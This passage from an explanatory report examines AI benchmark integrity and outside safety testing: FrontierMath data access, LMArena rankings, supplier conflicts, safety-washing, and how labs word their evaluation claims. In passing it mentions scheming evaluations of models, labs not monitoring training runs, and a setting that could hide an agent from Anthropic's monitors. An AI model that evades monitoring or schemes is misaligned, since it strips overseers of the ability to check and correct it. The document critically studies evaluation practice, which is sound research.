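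Epoch's descriptions of the holdout set were confusing. Besiroglu wrote that a set unseen by OpenAI "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI would see the 50 problems but not their solutions. Withholding the solutions still helps, but a determined lab could pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

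Holdout sets can also leak when they are used. To test a model that runs only on a lab's servers, Epoch has to send its questions there, and the lab could in principle recover them from its logs. Some labs offer services that keep no logs, but outsiders have to take the lab's word for that too.

### Two scores for o3

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at o3's launch that the model got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing power to answer each question. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely. But part of the gap came from OpenAI's choice of which score to advertise. BusinessGhana reported that the results OpenAI had published in December also contained a lower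 score, which matched Epoch's.

The model released to the public also differed from the December version, which ARC Prize had tested on its own reasoning puzzles. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI confirmed the difference and said users would get less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI explained that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

Epoch AI's testing methods may also explain part of the gap. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let it work for longer. In November 2025, Epoch raised its own limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. Its early scores may therefore be a little low for some models.

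The two tests also used different problems, with 180 in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch's later one. The difference in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. On OpenAI's set, o3 solved about 45 problems (25.2%). If all 45 were also in Epoch's set and o3 solved only those, it would still have scored about 16%.

A smaller model, o3-mini, gives a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released it on the day it reported the score. OpenAI (2025) announced that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt when it could use Python, but called the figure provisional. Epoch measured 11%. Glazer didn't know what OpenAI's higher scores for the two models meant, but suggested they came from some combination of extreme computing power, tools, surrounding software and majority votes among many answers. Glazer was fairly sure the public had no way to get that performance.

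None of this is good evidence that OpenAI cheated. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably have done well on Epoch's test too, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of those problems. Selection could add a few points, as in the example of the 20 versions, but is very unlikely to add 15. It is fairer to criticise OpenAI for promoting a score its customers couldn't reproduce, on a test it owned, before anyone independent had checked it.

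Gaps between reported and independently measured scores also occur on tests that no lab owns. Anthropic reported 65% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings. It also compared many developers' scores on the same test with its own, found that most matched closely, and concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. But anyone can get the GPQA questions, so labs know that others will check their scores.

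### FrontierMath in 2026

Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. For future benchmarks, Epoch promised to keep ownership, offer AI companies equal access, tell every contributor about industry funding in advance and name the funders at release. It could not apply all these terms to FrontierMath, which OpenAI already owned. OpenAI had also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems.

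Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* shows how the access worked in early 2026. The figures exclude a few math problems that Epoch has made public.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the held-out set | 42% | 55% |

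If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have scored higher on the problems it had seen than on the held-out ones. The model did score 10 points higher on Tiers 1–3, but only 53 problems in those tiers were held out. A score near 50% on 53 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way (1.96 × √(0.25/53)), so chance could easily produce such a gap.

On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 50% on the held-out problems and 18% on the rest. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an unfair advantage on the others. Epoch says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. The holdout sets therefore show no clear sign of leaked solutions, but they are too small to rule out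 a moderate effect.

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore distorted the percentages that labs advertised more than the comparisons between models.

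Faulty problems can help detect leaks, because a model that has memorised the official answer will repeat it even when the problem as worded has a different answer. Epoch found one public problem with an error in its wording, and several models had given the right answer to the problem as stated. Comparing the answers of OpenAI's models with the official answers to any misstated private problems would be a useful check.

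Epoch's newer tests use problems that nobody has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. In July 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch is the sole owner and sells anyone access to the verifiers. This is fairer than an exclusive contract, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. A lab with access could also use a verifier in training, because it grades solutions automatically.

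Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a second test, made up of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems and the testing code are public, and each model gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, but Epoch kept the model's official score at 3% and reported the extra attempts separately. If OpenAI had presented o3's two scores this way in December 2024, there would have been much less dispute about them.

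Epoch AI still works for the companies it measures. Its list of 2026 work includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for OpenAI, and an evaluation of a mathematics system for Google DeepMind. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, with no confidentiality agreement, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4. That is a good sign, since a supplier trying to please xAI would have left the result out. Most of Epoch's money comes from donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it could probably survive losing a lab's business. But it also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. If these include shares in a company whose models it tests, Epoch has the kind of conflict of interest that Anthropic wants evaluators to avoid.

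### When a customer buys into the supplier

Scale AI sold human-written and human-rated data to most of the leading labs. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it had started winding this down earlier.

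The rival labs had reason to worry, even though Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data, and Meta's shares carried no voting rights. A lab that orders thousands of examples of a particular kind of legal reasoning reveals that its models are bad at that reasoning and that the lab plans to improve them. Scale's staff could learn this from the orders alone, even if Meta never saw the data.

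Scale also ran public leaderboards that ranked its customers' models, and the US government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had chosen it as an outside evaluator a few months before the deal. After the deal, Scale's largest outside shareholder was one of the companies it ranked. Google could protect its secrets by taking its business elsewhere, but readers of the leaderboards had no similar way to guard against possible bias in the rankings. The deal doesn't show that Scale changed any score, but a supplier can stop looking neutral after a single transaction, however carefully it has built its tests.

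### The dispute over LMArena

LMArena runs a popular website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings. If one model is rated D points above another, voters should prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 64% of the time for a 100-point lead. Labs can also train on the votes, and LMArena shares some of the data with the labs whose models it ranks.

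In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that this system favoured a few large companies. LMArena let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had received 29.7% between them.

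To measure how much LMArena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said its private testing was no secret and was open to every developer, so one company's decision to submit more models did not make the system unfair to another. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI model as judge, so the 112% gain was weak evidence of how people would vote. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the dispute.

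A lab that tests many versions privately can get a higher rating by luck, but this advantage is smaller than it may seem. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. That could move a model several places in a close ranking, but a model that really was 20 points better than another would win only about 53% of votes between them. New votes after release would also gradually remove the error.

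Private testing gives a more lasting advantage to a company that uses it to learn what voters like. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released, and admitted this in April 2025, BusinessGhana reported. More votes would not have corrected that rating, because voters did prefer the experimental version. LMArena's answer on equal access is reasonable but incomplete, because a small developer can't afford to build 27 versions. Publishing how many versions each company had tested would have helped readers judge the rankings without revealing much about any unreleased model.

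### The market for training tasks

As labs began to train models to act as agents, they needed more training environments, which combine tasks with automatic grading. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Prices and contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's training any one supplier provided.

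People move easily between this market and the organisations that measure AI. Besiroglu, who had apologised for FrontierMath, left Epoch with three colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work. Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, had left earlier to start Apollo Research. Building environments and building tests take much the same skills, because both need a realistic task and a grader the model can't exploit.

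Some companies sell to AI labs and also test the labs' models. Mercor recruits professionals to produce training data for labs, and it publishes APEX, a test of how well the labs' models do professional work. Epoch sells verifiers and also tests models, and in 2025 it worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark. Such a firm knows what makes a task realistic, but it may be tempted to publish tests that resemble the tasks it sells. Its customers' scores would then rise, which would look like proof that the product works. The firm could reduce this problem by asking an organisation that sells nothing to the labs to write the test.

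### Do safety-minded suppliers speed up AI?

Some of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems probably hoped to help the world notice when AI became dangerous. Critics in the discussion below *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that the mathematicians had instead helped OpenAI make AI more capable. The critics could be right even if OpenAI kept its promise. AI research consists largely of trying many changes and keeping those that work, and a lab needs hard, reliable tests to tell which ones do. A lab that can run such a test whenever it wants can use it on dozens of small experimental models. If an outsider tests only the finished model, the lab learns how much progress it has made but gets little help in making more.

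One reply is that labs already have vast numbers of hard problems. Another commenter estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily have spent on hiring mathematicians itself. If OpenAI would have done that, Epoch's work brought more capable models forward by a few months at most. However, a nonprofit may attract experts whom a lab could not, or persuade them to work for less. The more its reputation for public-spirited research helps it do this, the harder it is to claim that the lab would have got the same material anyway.

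Defenders also argue that Epoch AI's work informs the public. A commenter who thought Epoch had made a mistake still expected the benefits of informing the world to outweigh the harm from faster AI progress. FrontierMath gave governments and researchers an early sign of how quickly AI was improving at mathematics, and Epoch could publish scores for every company's models. Epoch takes no position on whether advancing AI is good. It accepts that its projects may speed AI up or slow it down, and chooses them for what the public can learn from them.

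That is a consistent policy for a research group, but it won't satisfy a contributor who believes that faster progress is dangerous. To them, the information's value depends on whether anyone acts on it. They might accept some acceleration in exchange for a warning that leads to better safeguards, but not for a record score that only attracts more investment.

Safety data also varies in how much it adds to a model's abilities. Examples of dangerous requests help a lab teach its model to refuse them and add little to what the model can do. They also make the product easier to sell, but most people would accept that. Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier to share. METR's research-engineering tasks measure whether a model could speed up AI research, and training on them might make the model better at it. A supplier of such tests therefore has a much stronger reason to keep them from the lab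 than a supplier of refusal data does.

The supplier can keep the questions to itself, run the test when a model is nearly finished, and give the lab only the score. The public still gets its measurement, but the lab loses most of the help the test would give its experiments. This costs the supplier more, since it has to pay for computing power and work out how to get the best results from an unfamiliar model. Epoch's benchmark run on the Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000, and extra attempts brought the total to more than $220,000. A lab may also pay less for a test it can't use whenever it likes. Donors who want trustworthy measurements could cover the difference. They already fund most of Epoch's work.

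## Safety-washing: when an outside test is offered as proof

Safety-washing is presenting an activity as stronger evidence of safety than it is. A lab does this with an outside test when it encourages people to believe more than the result supports. This can happen even if the test is careful and worthwhile, the testers are honest and the lab reports the result accurately.

### Where the term comes from

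Lizka Vaintrob's essay *Beware safety-washing*, online by early 2023, modelled the term on "greenwashing". In a classic example of greenwashing, hotels asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment, and saved money on laundry. Food companies do something similar when they put a picture of a rustic farm on eggs from an industrial farm. Vaintrob acknowledged that a very similar post about safety-washing had already appeared on the forum LessWrong.

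Vaintrob defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't the case. The definition used here also covers overstating the evidence about a model that happens to be safe. Suppose a lab releases a harmless model after a test that couldn't have detected any danger, and says the test proved the model harmless. People now correctly believe the model is harmless, but they have also learned to trust a useless test, which the lab can use again on its next model.

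According to Vaintrob, a company might focus on whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or publicise its safety team without giving the team much power. People may then work for or invest in a company they would otherwise have avoided. The company also has less reason to do expensive safety work if it can get the credit without it. Vaintrob suggested outside validation as one remedy, similar to the Certified Humane label on food, but warned that companies might game such schemes.

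### Weak tests, mistakes and audit-washing

A lab can report a weak test without safety-washing if it describes the test honestly. In GPT-4's 2023 system card, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that the outside test of the model's autonomy was too limited for a reliable judgement. Citing that test as proof that GPT-4 was safe would have been safety-washing.

A lab can also overstate its evidence by mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its model's reasoning, then looked again and corrected itself. Outsiders often can't tell at first whether an overstatement is deliberate, so they learn more from what the lab does after someone points out the problem. A mistake becomes safety-washing if the lab keeps making the claim after learning that it is wrong.

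Audit-washing is a related problem, in which a company uses an audit to suggest more than the auditor checked, or describes a looser review as an audit. METR had to deny that it had audited anyone. Real audits can be misused too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises the Illinois law that will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors will get unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the report. But they will check whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, not whether its models are safe. A company with a lax framework could pass honestly and then advertise itself as "independently audited".

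### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

Some researchers use "safetywashing" more narrowly, to mean passing off a gain in a model's general ability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily popular safety benchmarks allow this.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of general ability.

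They then ranked the same models by their scores on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking by ability. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour in these results:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
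|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
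| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore more closely tied to general ability than ability tests typically were to one another. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general ability. A lab could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

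The choice of formula can have the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns its answers 70% confidence. Researchers sometimes measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, the score is the sum of a calibration error, (p − c)², and a second term, p(1 − p), where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right. Suppose one model always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another assigns 85% and is right 95% of the time. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. In the study, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure based only on the calibration error.

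If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a better score is poor evidence of any special effort on safety. The benchmark can still have value, because more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The biosecurity result is strongly but negatively correlated with capability, so a lab can't make a model look safer on that test by making it more capable.

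Ren and colleagues attributed some safetywashing to public relations and some to researchers who present ordinary AI research as safety work to win grants. They criticised Google DeepMind for using part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure when the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. They also concluded that theoretical work on alignment was a counterproductive guide to safety research. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, since a poor benchmark for an idea doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

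The correlations come from models available in 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But the study has influenced how people choose benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, where much of the team worked, now runs a dashboard of six safety benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute uses these benchmarks in its index and cites the study to explain why they measure something other than ability. The 2026 results give this some support. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a worse average than Grok 4.3 from xAI and GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which would be surprising if the dashboard only ranked models by ability.

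Using an independent tester doesn't solve this problem. Even if a tester with no ties to the lab ran TruthfulQA correctly and published an accurate score, the lab could still be wrong to call the score a safety result.

### How much likelier is the claim if the model is safe?

Readers can judge a lab's statement by asking how much more likely the lab would be to make it if the model were safe than if it were dangerous. If the statement is equally likely in both cases, it is no evidence of safety, even if it is true.

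Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is safe, then learns that a statement is true. If the statement had probability s of being true for a safe model and d for a dangerous one, the chance that the model is safe is now 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.2d).

Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe and 20 are dangerous, and that 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones would pass a good test. Then 76 safe models and 4 dangerous ones would pass, so a model that passed would have a 95% chance of being safe. If the testers had such limited access that 60% of the dangerous models passed, 12 dangerous models would pass along with the 76 safe ones, and the chance would be only 86%. The lab could truthfully say in either case that its model had "passed independent testing", but a model that passed the limited test would be nearly three times as likely to be dangerous.

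| What is true of the model | Safe models | Dangerous models | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body tested it | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| It passed a good test | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| It passed a limited test | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| It passed at least one of three limited tests | Almost 100% | 94% | 81% |
| It passed all three limited tests | 86% | 22% | 94% |

The statement "An outside body tested our model" leaves the reader's estimate at 80%, because a lab can say it whatever the testers found. It may show that the lab is willing to let outsiders in, but it gives information about the model only if labs with something to hide avoid testing. Even then, it becomes less informative as testing becomes routine.

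The last two rows show why it matters whether a lab reports every test. If a lab hires three testers and mentions only the one who found nothing, the reader learns almost nothing. If all three found nothing and the lab would have reported any failure, three limited tests are nearly as informative as one good test. This assumes the testers' errors are independent, but if all three had the same restricted access, they might all miss the same danger.

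These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But you can often tell whether a test's limits would raise or lower them. If testers can't turn off a model's safeguards or have only a few days, more of the dangerous models will pass. A lab that reports a pass without mentioning such limits makes the result look like stronger evidence than it is.

### What labs were really doing in 2024

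In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that many people concerned about AI safety wrongly believed METR was still testing the leading labs' models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. He found only one recent case of a lab sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator, in which Google DeepMind gave the British government's AI Safety Institute minimal access.

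He later corrected the post because he had missed the outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outside groups could query that model for several weeks and turn off its safety filters. The correction weakens his claim about Google but doesn't affect what he wrote about METR.

Stein-Perlman also objected to treating red teaming by individual experts as equivalent to a full evaluation. He estimated that a lab might give several experts about ten hours each with a model, whereas specialist evaluators had spent around 10,000 hours developing their tests. In both cases, a lab could truthfully say that "external experts" had tested its model.

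News reports and British government statements had said that labs had promised the institute access before release. Stein-Perlman could find no specific commitment behind these reports, and was puzzled that the labs hadn't clarified the matter. The labs could easily have corrected this flattering mistake. Letting it stand had much the same effect as safety-washing, though it doesn't quite qualify because they hadn't made the claim themselves.

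Outside testing has since become much more common at the leading labs. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI named five organisations that had tested the model's abilities or its tendency to scheme, at least one of which had more than two weeks of continuous access. But progress was slow enough that a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index still complained of "minimal overall investment" in third-party evaluations.

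According to the Future of Life Institute, laws in California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to summarise how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could comply by writing that it had used none. The European Union's code of practice goes further and requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already proven safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

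### The wording of the claims

Public pledges have tended to leave labs room to avoid thorough outside testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". A company that decided outside evaluation was never appropriate could arguably have kept this promise. The White House Accord of 2026 is firmer, but a lab could arguably meet it with brief tests before release. Citing a signature on either document as evidence about a particular model would be safety-washing, since a lab can sign before the model exists.

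In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI made the stronger claim that third-party assessments "help validate safety claims". Outsiders can validate a claim only if they are also able to find it false and tell someone. The contract excerpts in the same post required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models and even the terms of the agreement as confidential. Testers who found a claim false could therefore tell OpenAI, but OpenAI could stop them from telling the public.

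OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these excerpts, since nobody could have made this criticism without them. It also doesn't appear to have used its power crudely. METR said that one review by OpenAI had led to no changes in METR's "conclusions, takeaways or tone". Still, "help us check our safety claims" would have been more accurate than "validate".

The GPT-5.5 system card has a better example. It quotes Apollo Research as finding no evidence that "the evaluated checkpoint" posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. OpenAI kept two important limits, that Apollo tested a particular checkpoint and that its conclusion was relative to other models. The result is evidence that the risk hadn't risen much, but it doesn't show that the risk was low, because Apollo might have written the same thing if all the models had been equally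 dangerous.

The term "pre-deployment testing" is ambiguous. Most readers would take it to mean that outsiders test a model before anyone uses it for ordinary work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had deployed it broadly inside OpenAI. The tests came before public release, but too late to prevent harm from the first weeks or months of internal use. "Pre-release testing" would be clearer.

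A list of respected names can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI began its answer to the institute's question about outside tests by naming METR among its partners. It explained further down that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but had chosen not to evaluate it directly, because of limited capacity and a broader project with OpenAI. The full answer was honest, but someone who repeated only the first sentence would have credited OpenAI with a METR test that never took place.

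Meta's answer is harder to defend. The institute asked whether companies had commissioned tests from independent organisations, defined as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. Meta said yes and listed Scale AI first, the data supplier in which it had bought a 49% stake. Scale had tested whether Meta's Muse Spark model resisted harmful requests. Its work may have been sound, but Scale didn't meet the institute's definition of independent.

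Meta also listed Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design. They had helped with threat modelling and with designing and interpreting biosecurity tests. This work is useful, but it is closer to assisting with Meta's own evaluation than to checking it. Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular had tested Muse Spark, so Meta could have given a shorter and more convincing list.

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for independent tests of the most powerful models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted critics who saw this partly as an attempt by the companies to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight before selling shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused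 training of its most advanced models.

Both companies can have commercial motives and still be right that outsiders should test their models, but calling for future tests doesn't show that existing models are safe. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk was drawing attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Her concern resembles Vaintrob's worry about companies choosing a convenient kind of safety, although a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to emphasize existential risk.

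### Nine companies compared

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its July 2026 index covers nine AI companies, using public documents, a survey and grades from a panel of seven experts. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so it leaves out that autumn's embedded evaluations.

| Company and model | Outside testing before release | Who controlled what was published | Grade for risk assessment |
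|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British institutes; some had a version that refuses nothing | OpenAI had the final say over the system card, and pre-release results needed its approval | C+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The British institute, on cybersecurity and alignment; it could read the chain of thought | Anthropic wrote a summary; testers could publish after its review | C+ |
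| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis; relevant safety filters were off | Google wrote a summary and had the final say | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo and Irregular; at least one had a version that refuses nothing | Not stated | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None mentioned | Not applicable | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to Z.ai | Not applicable | F |
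| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public mention | Not applicable | F |

The grades cover outside testing together with the companies' own tests and their rewards for people who report faults, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+ even though OpenAI named five outside testers and Anthropic only one. The number of testers is also a poor measure of outside testing. The British institute could examine prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and the design of its monitors, and it probably learned more from them than several groups could have learned from ordinary access.

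OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and Google says it pays its testers for their time. Both companies say the payments don't depend on the results. The panel thought payment by developers limited the testers' independence. That concern is reasonable, but a company that didn't pay testers might get less testing.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of any company's own dangerous-capability tests for the models in the table. This finding slightly understates how much outside criticism Anthropic had accepted. By May 2026, METR had published two critical reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, though they concerned Claude Opus 4.6, the model before the one in the index.

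The reviewers themselves also raised the charge of safety-washing, objecting to companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the models hardly differed on the largest risks. The same objection applies to outside tests. A company whose model refuses more harmful requests than a rival's may deserve to advertise that, but it doesn't show that the company is better at preventing a catastrophe.

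The institute behind the index launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, so evidence that voluntary efforts are failing helps its cause. The panel's individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the members disagreed. But the institute published the companies' survey answers in detail, which lets readers check many of its judgements. Readers can find a small mistake this way. The institute's report states that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside tests came before or after internal deployment, but Meta had answered that its tests came before.

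### Objections to the charge

A reader of Vaintrob's essay objected that AI experts disagree about which safety methods work, whereas people can measure a company's carbon emissions or see how it treats animals. The reader worried that people would use the term "safety-washing" to attack anyone whose approach they disliked. For example, some researchers who sincerely believe that reducing bias and present-day harm is the most important safety work could be accused of safety-washing for focusing on it.

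Vaintrob accepted that this was a danger, but doubted that people agreed much about climate or food either. The objection is strong against anyone who calls a company's priorities safety-washing, but much weaker against a complaint about a particular claim, because people can see that Scale AI had financial ties to Meta, or that METR didn't evaluate GPT-5.5, without a theory of safe AI.

Agreeing on a standard might not end the problem. Another reader, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, reported that its standards seemed to have weakened and labels with low requirements to have multiplied because major companies got involved. A company that can choose between several certificates has a reason to choose the easiest.

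A second reply is that voluntary disclosure is better than none. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and much of what outsiders know about the tests comes from those answers. Even a flattering account of an outside test gives critics something to check. But companies can withdraw voluntary promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited the index as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Disclosure is most useful when it includes the terms and limits of a test, because those let readers judge the result.

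The most practical objection is that critics may end up rewarding silence. OpenAI faces criticism over the timing of its tests because it admitted when they took place, while DeepSeek avoids such criticism because it has disclosed nothing. If every disclosure leads to a bad headline, a company's lawyers may reasonably advise it to disclose less.

Critics can reduce this problem by counting silence against a company too. Suppose half of all models get the limited test described above, regardless of whether they are safe, and labs announce only the passes. Out of 80 safe models, 38 will have an announced pass and 42 will have no announcement. Out of 20 dangerous models, 6 will have an announced pass and 14 will have no announcement. A model with no announcement therefore has a 75% chance of being safe (42 out of 56), compared with 86% (38 out of 44) for a model with an announced pass. This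 gives readers reason to trust the model with no announcement less, even though the test is weak.

The index mostly follows this principle, since the companies that reported no outside testing received the lowest grades for risk assessment. But Z.ai, which said it had commissioned none, got the same F as companies that didn't answer. A separate grade for candour about testing would give companies in Z.ai's position a reason to keep answering.

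## Should a safety organisation work with the labs?

A safety organisation can test models at a lab's invitation, study them uninvited, or campaign for laws that bind every lab. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether accepting a lab's invitation makes catastrophe less likely.

### The case for collaboration

Supporters of working with the labs rely on four premises:

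1. Some important evidence about the danger exists only inside the labs.
2. Outsiders can get access to it by agreement.
3. What they learn changes decisions or informs the public.
4. Voluntary testing now prepares for binding rules later.

The premise about evidence is the easiest to defend. The public could not have discovered that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, or that changing one setting would hide an agent from Anthropic's monitors. The best objection is that nobody needs such details to decide whether the labs should be building these systems at all. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI makes this case in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The adviser thinks public warnings, such as the one leading AI experts gave about human extinction in 2023, are more useful than technical results without context. That may be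 true for someone trying to persuade a legislature to ban superintelligence, but a regulator deciding whether a particular lab can contain its agents would need the details.

Access by agreement has grown quickly. In 2023, testers could query early versions of GPT-4, and by 2026 METR had employee-like access at Anthropic. However, this access depends on the lab being willing, and several companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, including xAI and DeepSeek, disclosed no pre-release testing by outsiders. If the most careless companies are the least likely to invite a tester, agreements will produce the most evidence about the companies that pose the least danger. Supporters can reply that the most advanced models come from companies that do allow outside testing.

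The premise that outside evaluations change labs' decisions is more doubtful. The adviser knows of no model that an outside evaluation has "blocked, postponed or constrained" before its release, and the public record contains no clear counterexample. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, but this may not have changed Anthropic's plans. Other decisions matter too, though. OpenAI extended its monitoring after outsiders tested it, and changed its procedure for gpt-oss after outsiders criticised it.

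Informing the public can also backfire. One commenter on the essay argued that telling people who don't follow AI closely that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe may make them complacent, and that they will later wish someone had pushed them harder. The commenter therefore saw some merit in selectively sharing information that makes people more willing to act. This would be a poor policy for an evaluator, because readers who knew it held back reassuring results would have less reason to believe its alarming ones. The evaluator could instead publish reassuring results and say how soon it expects them to go out of date.

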